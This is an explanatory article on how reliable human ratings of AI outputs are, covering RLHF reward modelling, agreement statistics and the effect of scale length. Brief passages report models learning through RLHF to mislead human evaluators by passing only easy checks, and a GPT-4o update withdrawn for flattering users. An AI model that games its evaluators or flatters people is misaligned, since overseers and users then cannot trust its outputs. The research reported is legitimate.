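# How reliable human ratings of AI outputs are, and how many points a rating scale should have

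## How do human judgements become a training signal, and what does "reliable" mean?

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a system's outputs, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply or a score of 4 out of 5 for a summary. Developers use these judgements to train models and to decide which of two finished models is better. The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers adopted because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can recognise one. The people who give the judgements, called raters, may be crowd workers, hired specialists or users of the product.

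Human ratings are noisy. Two raters often give the same answer different scores, and one rater may score it differently on different days. One appealing remedy is to offer fewer options, on the theory that people can consistently tell good answers from bad ones but cannot tell a 71 from a 76. To judge that remedy, we need to know how ratings are used to train a model and what "reliable" means.

### From a judgement to a trained model

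Training runs in a loop. A model produces outputs, often several for the same prompt, and raters judge them. Engineers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an output. Finally, they train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as two alternating phases, reward learning and then fairly conventional reinforcement learning. The reward model is needed because the second phase requires far more scores than people could supply, and requires them immediately.

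OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Whether users like a response was one of several considerations, along with correctness and safety.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that are easy to confuse: what the developers want, such as a program that works; what a rater with a few minutes says about the program; and what the reward model predicts the rater would say. Training directly optimizes for the prediction, so the raters' habits and mistakes reach the trained model indirectly, through the reward model.

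The large developers mostly keep secret how they collect their judgements. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Most of what outsiders know about rater reliability therefore comes from research datasets.

### One answer, five formats

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the capital of France and gets this reply, an example from Lambert, in *Lecture 8*: "Paris is the capital of France, known for the Eiffel Tower." A rater could respond in any of these ways (the 4 out of 5 is Lambert's, the other entries are illustrations):

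| Format | What the rater does | What the dataset holds |
|---|---|---|
| Good/bad | Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Good |
| 1 to 5 | Picks a whole number | 4 |
| 0 to 100 slider | Marks a point on a line | 78 |
| Choice between two | Reads it beside a bare "Paris." and picks one | The longer answer wins |
| Choice with strength | As above, and also marks how much better | The longer answer is slightly better |

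The first three are ratings, which score one output by itself. They differ in granularity, the number of distinct answers the scale allows, which ranges from two to a continuous line. The last two are comparisons. Strength scales vary in length. A common version has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points, which leaves no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one output.

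Most teams train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information. Lambert reports that even when raters mark how strongly they prefer an output, training usually uses only which output they preferred. Teams can also convert ratings into comparisons. For example, the UltraFeedback dataset pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Kaufmann and colleagues give the usual argument for comparing answers rather than scoring them individually. A rater scoring a single answer has no reference point and must stay consistent without one, whereas in a comparison the other answer is the reference point. However, each comparison carries little information, because the result is the same whether the losing answer was nearly as good or nonsense.

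To get from such choices to a number for each answer, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of answers A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A's reward is higher by 1, a rater should choose A about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction. It also allows for inconsistent choices, predicting an even split when two answers have equal rewards.

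The formula assumes that every answer has a fixed place on a single scale. Lambert doubts this, because preferences shift with framing and drift during labelling. In complicated cases they can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that pattern.

### Consistent is not the same as correct

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture.

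Human judgements can be reliable in two ways. Inter-rater reliability is how far different people give the same item the same judgement. Intra-rater reliability, or self-consistency, is how far one person gives the same judgement when shown the same item again. A rater can be highly self-consistent and still disagree with everyone else, for instance by always marking down answers that use bullet points. The classical measure of reliability treats each observed score as a true score plus random error, and calculates the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from the true scores. For categorical answers, researchers use agreement coefficients, which also correct for matches that occur by chance.

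Averaging several raters' scores reduces random error but not errors that all the raters share. Agreement statistics cannot detect shared errors, because these errors do not make the raters disagree.

Wen and colleagues give an example of how raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. They asked ten students with Python experience to decide, within ten minutes each, whether programs written by an AI model were correct. In a pilot, the students mostly ran a few easy tests, 2.4 per program on average, without large numbers or awkward inputs. Everyone who checks this way will agree that a program is correct if it works on easy inputs, even if it fails on hard ones.

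The correlations fit this explanation. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only at 0.49 with correctness, meaning whether the program passed the full set of tests. If the students agreed only because their verdicts tracked correctness, the verdicts of two equally accurate students should have correlated at about 0.49 squared, or 0.24. Most of their agreement must have come from something else they had in common, probably the easy tests. Wen and colleagues then trained a model to pass just the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for what the students checked. Human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

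People also share errors when judging less technical work. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) studied people evaluating chatbot answers over three rounds. They tended to treat density and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an added reward signal. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI found that this kind of data can favour agreeable responses.

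When people rate programs, their judgements can be factually wrong. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for matters of taste a true reward may not exist. Validity is then hard even to define, and high agreement may only mean that the raters are alike.

### What goes into a single rating

A simple model helps to keep the sources of error apart:

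$$\text{score} = \text{round}(\text{level} + \text{spread} \times \text{quality} + \text{error})$$

The level is the score a rater habitually gives to an answer of average quality. Severe raters have a low level and lenient raters have a high one. The spread is how many points the score rises when quality rises by one unit, so a rater with a small spread uses less of the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) calls a small spread "centrality" when the scores bunch in the middle, as when a rater gives only 3, 4 or 5 on a seven-point scale. The error is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as a lapse of attention or a slip of the mouse. Rounding moves the result to the nearest point on the scale.

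Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, score four answers on a slider from 0 to 100. Ana has a level of 60 and a spread of 25, while Ben has a level of 80 and a spread of 5. This example ignores random error for now.

| Answer | Quality | Ana, slider | Ben, slider | Either one, standardised | Ana, 1 to 5 | Ben, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | −1.2 | 30 | 74 | −1.34 | 2 | 4 |
| X | −0.4 | 50 | 78 | −0.45 | 3 | 4 |
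| Y | 0.4 | 70 | 82 | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 1.2 | 90 | 86 | 1.34 | 5 | 4 |

Ana's and Ben's slider scores differ by 44 points on answer W, yet both raters put the answers in the same order, with the same relative spacing. Standardisation per rater subtracts each rater's own mean from their scores, then divides by that rater's own standard deviation. This removes the differences in level and spread, and the two columns become identical.

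The last two columns show the same opinions on a five-point scale, if each rater picks the nearest of five marks placed at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Ben now gives four 4s. His standard deviation is zero, standardisation has nothing to divide by, and no later correction can bring back the order he saw. (A real Ben might well stretch his answers if he had only five to choose from. How far people do this is an empirical matter.)

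Random error also survives standardisation. Suppose both raters mistakenly score answer X five points too high. Ana's 55 for X is still well below her 70 for Y, but Ben's 83 for X is now above his 82 for Y. Five points is a fifth of a unit of quality for Ana and a whole unit for Ben. Dividing by Ben's small spread enlarges his errors along with his opinions.

Standardising can even distort scores when raters see different answers. If Ana scores only Y and Z, and Ben only W and X, each rater's standardised scores are one −1 and one +1, so X, the second-worst answer, ties with Z, the best. The remedy is to have several people score enough of the same answers to show whether a low average comes from a harsh rater or a poor batch.

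With overlap, researchers can estimate the raters and the outputs together instead of standardising each rater separately. The standard tool comes from educational testing and goes by the name of many-facet Rasch model. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use, the log-odds that a rater gives one category rather than the category just below it are

$$\text{quality} - \text{difficulty of the criterion} - \text{severity of the rater} - \text{threshold}$$

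Each rater has their own thresholds, the points at which an output moves up a category, and the pattern of these thresholds shows how that rater uses the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies a similar model to five-category ratings of summaries, but uses one set of thresholds for all the human raters. That version can capture how severe a rater is, but not an individual rater's tendency to favour the middle categories.

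Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted their statistical model to 6,312 ratings that 15 trained raters had given, on seven-point scales, to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Among the AI systems, one trained without human feedback had the highest raw average. After the correction for rater differences, two systems trained on human feedback scored higher than all the other systems and the human-written summaries.

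A reordering this large is somewhat suspect. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater should have lowered every system's score by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model to each system separately because they could not estimate a joint version, so the 19 quality scales are only loosely comparable. They call the result a proof of concept.

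Rounding to the nearest point also assumes that the points are in order and evenly spaced, which is often not the case. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions, nine of them with five options. For the human ratings, options had to be merged on seven of those nine questions to get a scale that worked properly. The question about genocide went from five options to two. When nine AI models answered the same questions, their thresholds between options on the violence question were out of order, although their agreement on it was high, at 0.758 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect.

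The rating model also assumes that each answer has a single quality that all raters perceive, but raters sometimes disagree about what quality is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports on experts who judged AI responses in mental health settings. On one factor, boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, which means that under 9% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. The paper attributes this to the experts' different frameworks and warns that averaging their scores gives a label that matches nobody's judgement. Standardising the scores doesn't help, because the experts disagree about which answer is better, not only about how to use the scale.

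### Two intuitions about short scales

The rating model is compatible with two opposed intuitions about how many points a scale should have. The first is that fewer options leave less room for inconsistency. A rater who marks an answer 71 today and 76 next week is inconsistent on the slider, but she would give it a 4 both times on the five-point scale.

According to the second, fewer options lose information. Ben had good opinions about the four answers, and the five-point scale captured none of them. A short scale can also magnify wavering instead of hiding it. A rater who drifts from 61 to 64 on the slider crosses the boundary between 3 and 4, so a three-point change becomes a full category, which is a quarter of the five-point scale's range.

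## How is agreement measured, and why does the scale change the answer?

A 71 and a 76 are a disagreement if only identical scores count, but close to agreement if distance counts. Statisticians have formulas for both views, and the choice of formula can decide whether a coarse scale or a fine one looks more reliable. Suppose two raters, A and B, score the same ten answers out of 10:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
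|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Rater B | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| A minus B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

These raters' scores never differ by more than a point, and their averages are 5.9 and 5.7. Most people would say the raters have similar opinions of the answers.

### Counting exact matches

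Percent agreement is the share of items that both raters give the same score. A and B match on answers 2 and 9, so their agreement is 20%.

Two raters sometimes agree by chance, and how often depends on the number of categories in the scale. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, repeat a warning from 1955 that percent agreement favours scales with few categories. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time with two categories, a third of the time with three, and about 1% of the time on a slider from 0 to 100.

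Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced the usual correction, called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse than chance. To find $P_e$, keep each rater's own mix of scores but pair the scores at random. A gives an 8 to two answers in ten and B to three in ten, so they would both give an 8 with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The same sum gives 0.01 each for scores of 9, 6 and 4, and 0.02 each for 5 and 2. B never uses 7 or 3, so those add nothing. The total is 0.13, and

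$$\kappa = \frac{0.20 - 0.13}{1 - 0.13} = 0.08$$

By this measure, A and B agree barely more than chance would predict, even though their ratings never differ by more than a point. This is because kappa treats a 9 against an 8 the same as a 9 against a 2. Cohen designed it for nominal categories, meaning labels with no order, where one disagreement can't be smaller than another.

Fleiss' kappa, the common version for three or more raters, also ignores the order of the categories. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored the answers of a chatbot for students from 0 to 2. Fleiss' kappa came out lower than a coefficient that allows for order, because the raters often split between 1 and 2 on correctness. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI systems and found five that mistakenly applied an unweighted kappa to ordered categories. One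 of them reported 0.32 on a five-point scale, but many of the disagreements behind that figure could have been small.

### Giving credit for near misses

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, dealt with this by attaching a penalty to each possible pair of scores:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed penalty}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}$$

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of points between the two scores, and with quadratic weights it is that number squared. A and B differ by one point on eight answers and agree on the other two. Because one squared is one, the average observed penalty is 0.8 with both weightings.

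For the chance penalty, pair each of A's ten scores with each of B's ten, which makes 100 pairs. The average distance is 2.64. The average squared distance is A's variance plus B's variance plus the squared gap between their averages, or 4.89 + 5.81 + 0.04 = 10.74. Then

$$\text{linear: } 1 - \frac{0.8}{2.64} = 0.70 \qquad \text{quadratic: } 1 - \frac{0.8}{10.74} = 0.93$$

The same twenty scores therefore give 0.08, 0.70 or 0.93, and the data alone can't establish which is right. Quadratic weights are standard in automated essay scoring, but *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) cautions that a fixed quadratic penalty may not match what the points on a scale mean. If a developer keeps only answers that score 8 or more, the difference between 7 and 8 matters far more than the difference between 3 and 4, and no standard set of weights reflects that.

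Weighted kappa handles only two raters, and both must score every item. Large rating projects rarely work like that. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and tolerates missing scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole dataset, regardless of who gave them or to which item. The user has to choose how to measure the disagreement between two scores $c$ and $k$:

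- **Nominal:** 0 if the scores are identical and 1 otherwise.
- **Interval:** the squared difference, $(c-k)^2$, which assumes evenly spaced points.
- **Ordinal:** the squared difference in rank, $\left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$, where $n_g$ is how often the raters used score $g$. This assumes only that the points are in order.

In the interval version, $D_o$ is again 0.8. The twenty scores average 5.8, and their squared deviations from that average add up to 107.2. Dividing by 19 gives a variance of 5.64. The average squared difference between two scores is twice the variance, 11.28, so alpha is 1 − 0.8/11.28 = 0.93.

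In the ordinal version, a one-point gap counts for more when the raters used the two scores more often. They used 8 five times and 9 twice, so the distance between those scores is 5 + 2 − 3.5 = 3.5, or 12.25 when squared. They used 2 three times and 3 once, so the distance between those scores is 2, or 4 when squared. Averaging the squared distances over the ten answers gives a $D_o$ of 6.35. $D_e$ is 68.3, so alpha is 0.91.

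For nominal alpha, two scores drawn at random from the twenty are identical with probability 40/380, or 0.105, so alpha is (0.20 − 0.105)/(1 − 0.105) = 0.11. Nominal alpha for two raters is close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, as Artstein and Poesio's algebra shows, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, treats them as equivalent. Kappa keeps the two raters' scores separate when estimating chance agreement, while alpha pools them, which alone would lower the result here to 0.06. Alpha also corrects for small samples by never pairing a score with itself, which, with only twenty scores, raises the result to 0.11.

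The spread is smaller in Krippendorff's own worked example, where four observers coded twelve items from 1 to 5. The same data gave an alpha of 0.743 as nominal, 0.815 as ordinal and 0.849 as interval. An alpha reported without its difference function is therefore hard to interpret. Researchers who collect two kinds of feedback may need two versions of alpha. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used interval alpha for five-point ratings of machine translations and ordinal alpha for choices between two translations.

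### Measures based on variance and on order

The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers, is the usual choice for numerical scores, including slider positions. One common version, for $k$ raters who all score every answer, is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_{\text{answers}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{answers}} + (k-1)\,MS_{\text{error}}}$$

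The first mean square, 11.467 in the example, is $k$ times the variance of the answers' average scores. The second, 0.422, is the variance left after removing each answer's average and each rater's average. The result is (11.467 − 0.422)/(11.467 + 0.422) = 0.93.

This version measures consistency, so it is unaffected by a rater who is harsher than the others by the same amount every time. Another version measures absolute agreement and counts that harshness as error. Here it also gives 0.93, because A and B have nearly the same average. James lists other variants, including some for the average of several raters' scores, which come out higher than those for a single rater. Readers of a paper that reports only "ICC" can't tell which version it used.

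Kendall's W uses only the order of the answers, which suits datasets where people rank several outputs for each prompt. Convert each rater's scores to ranks, add up the ranks for each answer, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. With $m$ raters and $n$ answers,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

If the raters agree, some answers get high ranks from everyone and others get low ranks, so the rank totals spread out. In the example, the totals run from 2.5 for answer 9 to 18.5 for answer 10, $S$ is 309, and W is 3,708/3,960 = 0.94. Correcting for tied scores raises W to 0.96. This overstates the agreement slightly, because W does not correct for chance. Two raters whose rankings are unrelated get a W of about 0.5. A W of 0.96 here corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of 0.92.

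| Measure | Where it fits | What counts as disagreement | Ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A quick description of any categories | Any difference | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | Any difference | 0.08 |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered scale | Distance, or distance squared | 0.70 or 0.93 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, gaps allowed | Nominal, ordinal or interval distance | 0.11, 0.91 or 0.93 |
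| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Squared distance, with or without severity | 0.93 |
| Kendall's W | Several raters ranking the same outputs | Order only | 0.96 |

The last four rows are nearly equal (apart from linear weights and nominal alpha) only because A and B use the scale in the same way. Ana and Ben, the two slider users from the previous section, use it differently, because Ben kept his scores in a narrow, high range. Their correlation and W are both 1, but their intraclass correlation is 0.38 for consistency and 0.27 for absolute agreement, and their interval alpha is 0.13. Standardising each rater's scores would raise all of these to 1. It raises agreement less for real raters, because they also disagree about the answers themselves. For Kreutzer and colleagues' five-point ratings, standardising raised alpha from 0.231 to 0.282.

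### The same opinions on three scales

Suppose we convert A's and B's scores to coarser scales after the fact. Merging neighbouring points (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) gives a five-point scale. Calling every score of 6 or more "good" and the rest "bad" gives a two-point scale. On the two-point scale, A rates six answers good, B rates five good, and they differ only on answer 5. Chance agreement is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.80.

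| Scale | Exact agreement | Expected by chance | Unweighted kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points | 20% | 13% | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Five points | 40% | 23% | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Good/bad | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A and B have the same opinions in every row, but the good/bad scale looks more than four times as reliable as the ten-point scale when measured by exact agreement. The ten-point scale looks more reliable when measured by quadratic kappa.

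Exact agreement has to fall as a scale gains points, because raters give different scores whenever a boundary between categories lies between their opinions, and more points mean more boundaries. Suppose two raters' underlying opinions are always 8% of the scale apart, and the pair is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. They would agree exactly 91% of the time on a two-point scale, which has one boundary, 65% on a five-point scale, which has four, and 22% on a ten-point scale, which has nine.

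Correcting for chance doesn't solve this. In the same imaginary case, unweighted kappa is about 0.83, 0.56 and 0.13. It adjusts for matches that come from guessing but still counts every near miss as a full disagreement, and a finer scale turns more matches into near misses. A study that finds 85% agreement on thumbs-up/thumbs-down and 40% on a five-point scale is therefore very little evidence of which scale people use more consistently.

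Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement is no better for comparing scales, because one point is a larger share of a shorter scale. Two raters choosing at random would land within one point of each other 28% of the time on a ten-point scale, 52% on a five-point scale and 78% on a three-point scale.

Distance-weighted coefficients are the better basis for a comparison, but I would not take the 0.93 as proof that fine scales are better. It is high mostly because both raters can tell a 9 from a 2. Results for coarse scales also depend on where the boundary falls. If "good" meant 5 or more, A and B would agree on 80% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.52. If it meant 4 or more, they would agree on all of them. Rounding old scores also cannot show how people adapt when they have only two options.

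### When nearly every answer is good

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. In each row below, two raters judge 100 answers and agree on 90 of them:

| Both say good | Both say bad | Only A says good | Only B says good | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 88 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 87% | 0.23 | 0.89 |
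| 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the bottom row, each rater calls 95 answers good, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, or 90.5%. The observed agreement is slightly lower, at 90%. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox.

Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa values because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and a rater who pressed "good" every time without reading would also agree with most colleagues. They show that when bad answers are rare, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's "bad" verdicts that the other rater confirms. In the middle row, A calls seven answers bad and B confirms two of them, or 29%, which is close to the kappa of 0.23.

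When a sample contains almost no bad answers, a low kappa does not show that the raters were careless, because they had little chance to show that they could spot a bad answer. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked the output of an AI pipeline that collects reports of AI harms from social media. Kappa was 0.000 in the subsets where one of them chose the more common verdict every time. It had to be, because when one rater never varies, observed agreement always equals the agreement expected by chance, whatever the other rater does.

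Kappa can be low even when ratings are close, and weighting it doesn't always fix this. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the summaries' form were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet linear and quadratic weighted kappa were both −0.11. For another measure in the same paper, a count with well-spread values, they were 0.91 and 0.85.

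Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories it uses $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average share of answers that the raters call good, so expected agreement shrinks as ratings concentrate in one category. AC1 is stable, but in the bottom row it is 0.89 for two raters who never agreed that an answer was bad. The kappa of −0.05 is a more useful warning for anyone who wants ratings to catch bad answers.

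Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise using chance-corrected scores instead of percent agreement. Reporting both, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, is safer because a large gap between them is a sign of lopsided data. Reporting the table of raw counts is even better than reporting the two scores.

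A similar problem affects alpha, the intraclass correlation and ordinary correlations when all the answers are of similar quality. Artstein and Poesio show that interval alpha can also take this form:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of scores within an answer}}{\text{variance of all scores}}$$

Over the ten answers, the variance within an answer is 0.40 and the total variance is 5.64. If we keep only the four answers that both raters scored at 7 or above (answers 1, 2, 4 and 10), the variance within an answer hardly changes, at 0.375, but the total variance falls to 0.41. Alpha drops from 0.93 to 0.09, and the correlation between A and B from 0.93 to exactly zero, even though the raters are no less careful than before and still never differ by more than a point.

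An example with only four answers is extreme, but the effect is general. Raters who compare outputs from several strong models will tend to get lower coefficients than raters whose batch includes some nonsense. Alpha therefore depends on both the raters and the answers they rate, so a fair test of two scales has to use the same answers for both.

### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers compare their coefficient with a fixed standard, though Artstein and Poesio call deciding what level is adequate "little more than a black art". For alpha, the standards are 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.8 for firm ones. Artstein and Poesio trace these to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Jean Carletta introduced them to language research in an influential 1996 article. Krippendorff had proposed the lower figure very cautiously, and by 2004 he described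 even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard".

Landis and Koch (1977) introduced the verbal labels for kappa in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They used the labels to keep their wording consistent while discussing one example, and wrote that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary".

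The same ratings can get different agreement labels depending on how kappa is weighted. Two neurologists sorted 149 patients in Winnipeg into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none, and chose the same class for 43% of them. Unweighted kappa for their ratings is 0.21, which just reaches "fair". With quadratic weights it is 0.52, or "moderate".

The labels also create distinctions where there are none. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), AI models that judged answers similarly to humans had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816, so some count as "substantial" agreement and others as "almost perfect". The average kappa between pairs of humans was 0.801.

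Caban calls it a "category error" to use these labels as a pass mark for AI judges, and suggests minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. Setting a higher minimum when the stakes are higher is sensible, but the numbers are still conventions. They also don't carry over from one coefficient to another, since A and B fail all three minimums on nominal alpha and pass all three on interval alpha.

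A pass or fail is even less meaningful when the sample is small. On the good/bad scale, A and B have a kappa of 0.80, but it would have been 0.58 if B had called answer 9 good. James recommends reporting a confidence interval for this reason.

Aiming for a high agreement coefficient can also make the ratings worse. Kraus and Kroll describe a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were, using rules designed to make the coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

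## How much do people agree when they judge AI outputs?

Real raters rarely agree as closely as A and B did in the ten-answer example. When two people compare two answers from a language model, they typically pick the same one 65% to 85% of the time, while choosing at random would give 50%. Some published figures fall well outside that range. Much of the variation comes from how similar the answers are, what the raters have to decide and whether they can call a tie.

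### The early language-model projects

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI closely supervised the contractors whose comparisons it used to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The contractors first practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some of these they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They stayed on only if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

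The contractors agreed with each other 72% of the time, excluding comparisons where anyone was indifferent. On the subset that the researchers had labelled most heavily, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points). The researchers, who wrote the instructions, agreed with one another 73% of the time on that subset (±4 points), so they were apparently no more unanimous than the contractors.

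In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used a much broader mix of requests, mostly from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired to check whether the results held for other people, agreed 77.3% of the time.

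Anthropic's figure from the same year was lower. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that researchers and crowd workers agreed on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, a rate they called poor. They had selected workers for the quality of their writing, without checking agreement, and had largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would do as well as a smaller, more tightly checked dataset. The loose instructions may not explain the lower agreement, because the tasks, people and answers also differed from OpenAI's. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

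### Newer datasets and comparison sites

Since then, public websites have become a major source of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Chiang and colleagues checked such votes by asking two experts to judge the same pairs (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, and on 79.4% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The visitors' votes matched an expert's 73% to 83% of the time.

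Similar sites now serve specialists. *BigCodeArena* (2025) lets people run two models' programs before they vote. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists chose between AI-written research proposals.

Other projects involve more personal judgements. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) is about AI caregivers talking to people with dementia, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) is about how persuasive arguments are, and *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is about whether assistants leave users in charge of their own decisions. For everyday chatbot requests, *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual judgements behind two widely used datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been released with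 only combined labels.

| Source | What people judged | Raters | Format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BigCodeArena* | Programs, 470 sessions | Two experienced programmers | Choice between two | 83.2%, kappa 0.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Answers about scientific literature, 400 pairs | Two researchers with similar backgrounds | Choice, ties allowed | 82%, weighted kappa 0.76 |
| Chen and colleagues | Research proposals, 3,888 pairs | Two or more computer scientists | Choice, ties allowed | 56.8%, alpha 0.61 |
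| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Caregivers' replies, 400 pairs | Three per pair | Choice, ties allowed | Fleiss' kappa 0.52, alpha 0.59 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness of arguments | People who passed two attention checks | Choice between two | 56.0%, alpha 0.118 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, MultiPref | Chatbot answers, about 10,000 pairs | Four per pair | Choice with strength, ties allowed | Quadratic kappa 0.268 |
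| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Chatbot answers, about 12,000 pairs | Three to five per pair | Difference between two 1-to-5 ratings | Quadratic kappa 0.389 |
| *HumanAgencyBench* | 900 single answers | 468 crowd workers | Rating | Alpha 0.320, one person against the mean of the others |

Raters agreed almost equally often on the research proposals and the persuasive arguments, but the alphas were very different. For the arguments, 56% agreement is barely above the 50% expected by chance with two options. The computer scientists who rated the proposals could also call a tie. If their alpha takes the distance between ratings into account, it is most likely high because in most disagreements one rater picked a winner and the other called a tie, and few pairs of raters picked opposite winners.

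### Why the figures differ so much

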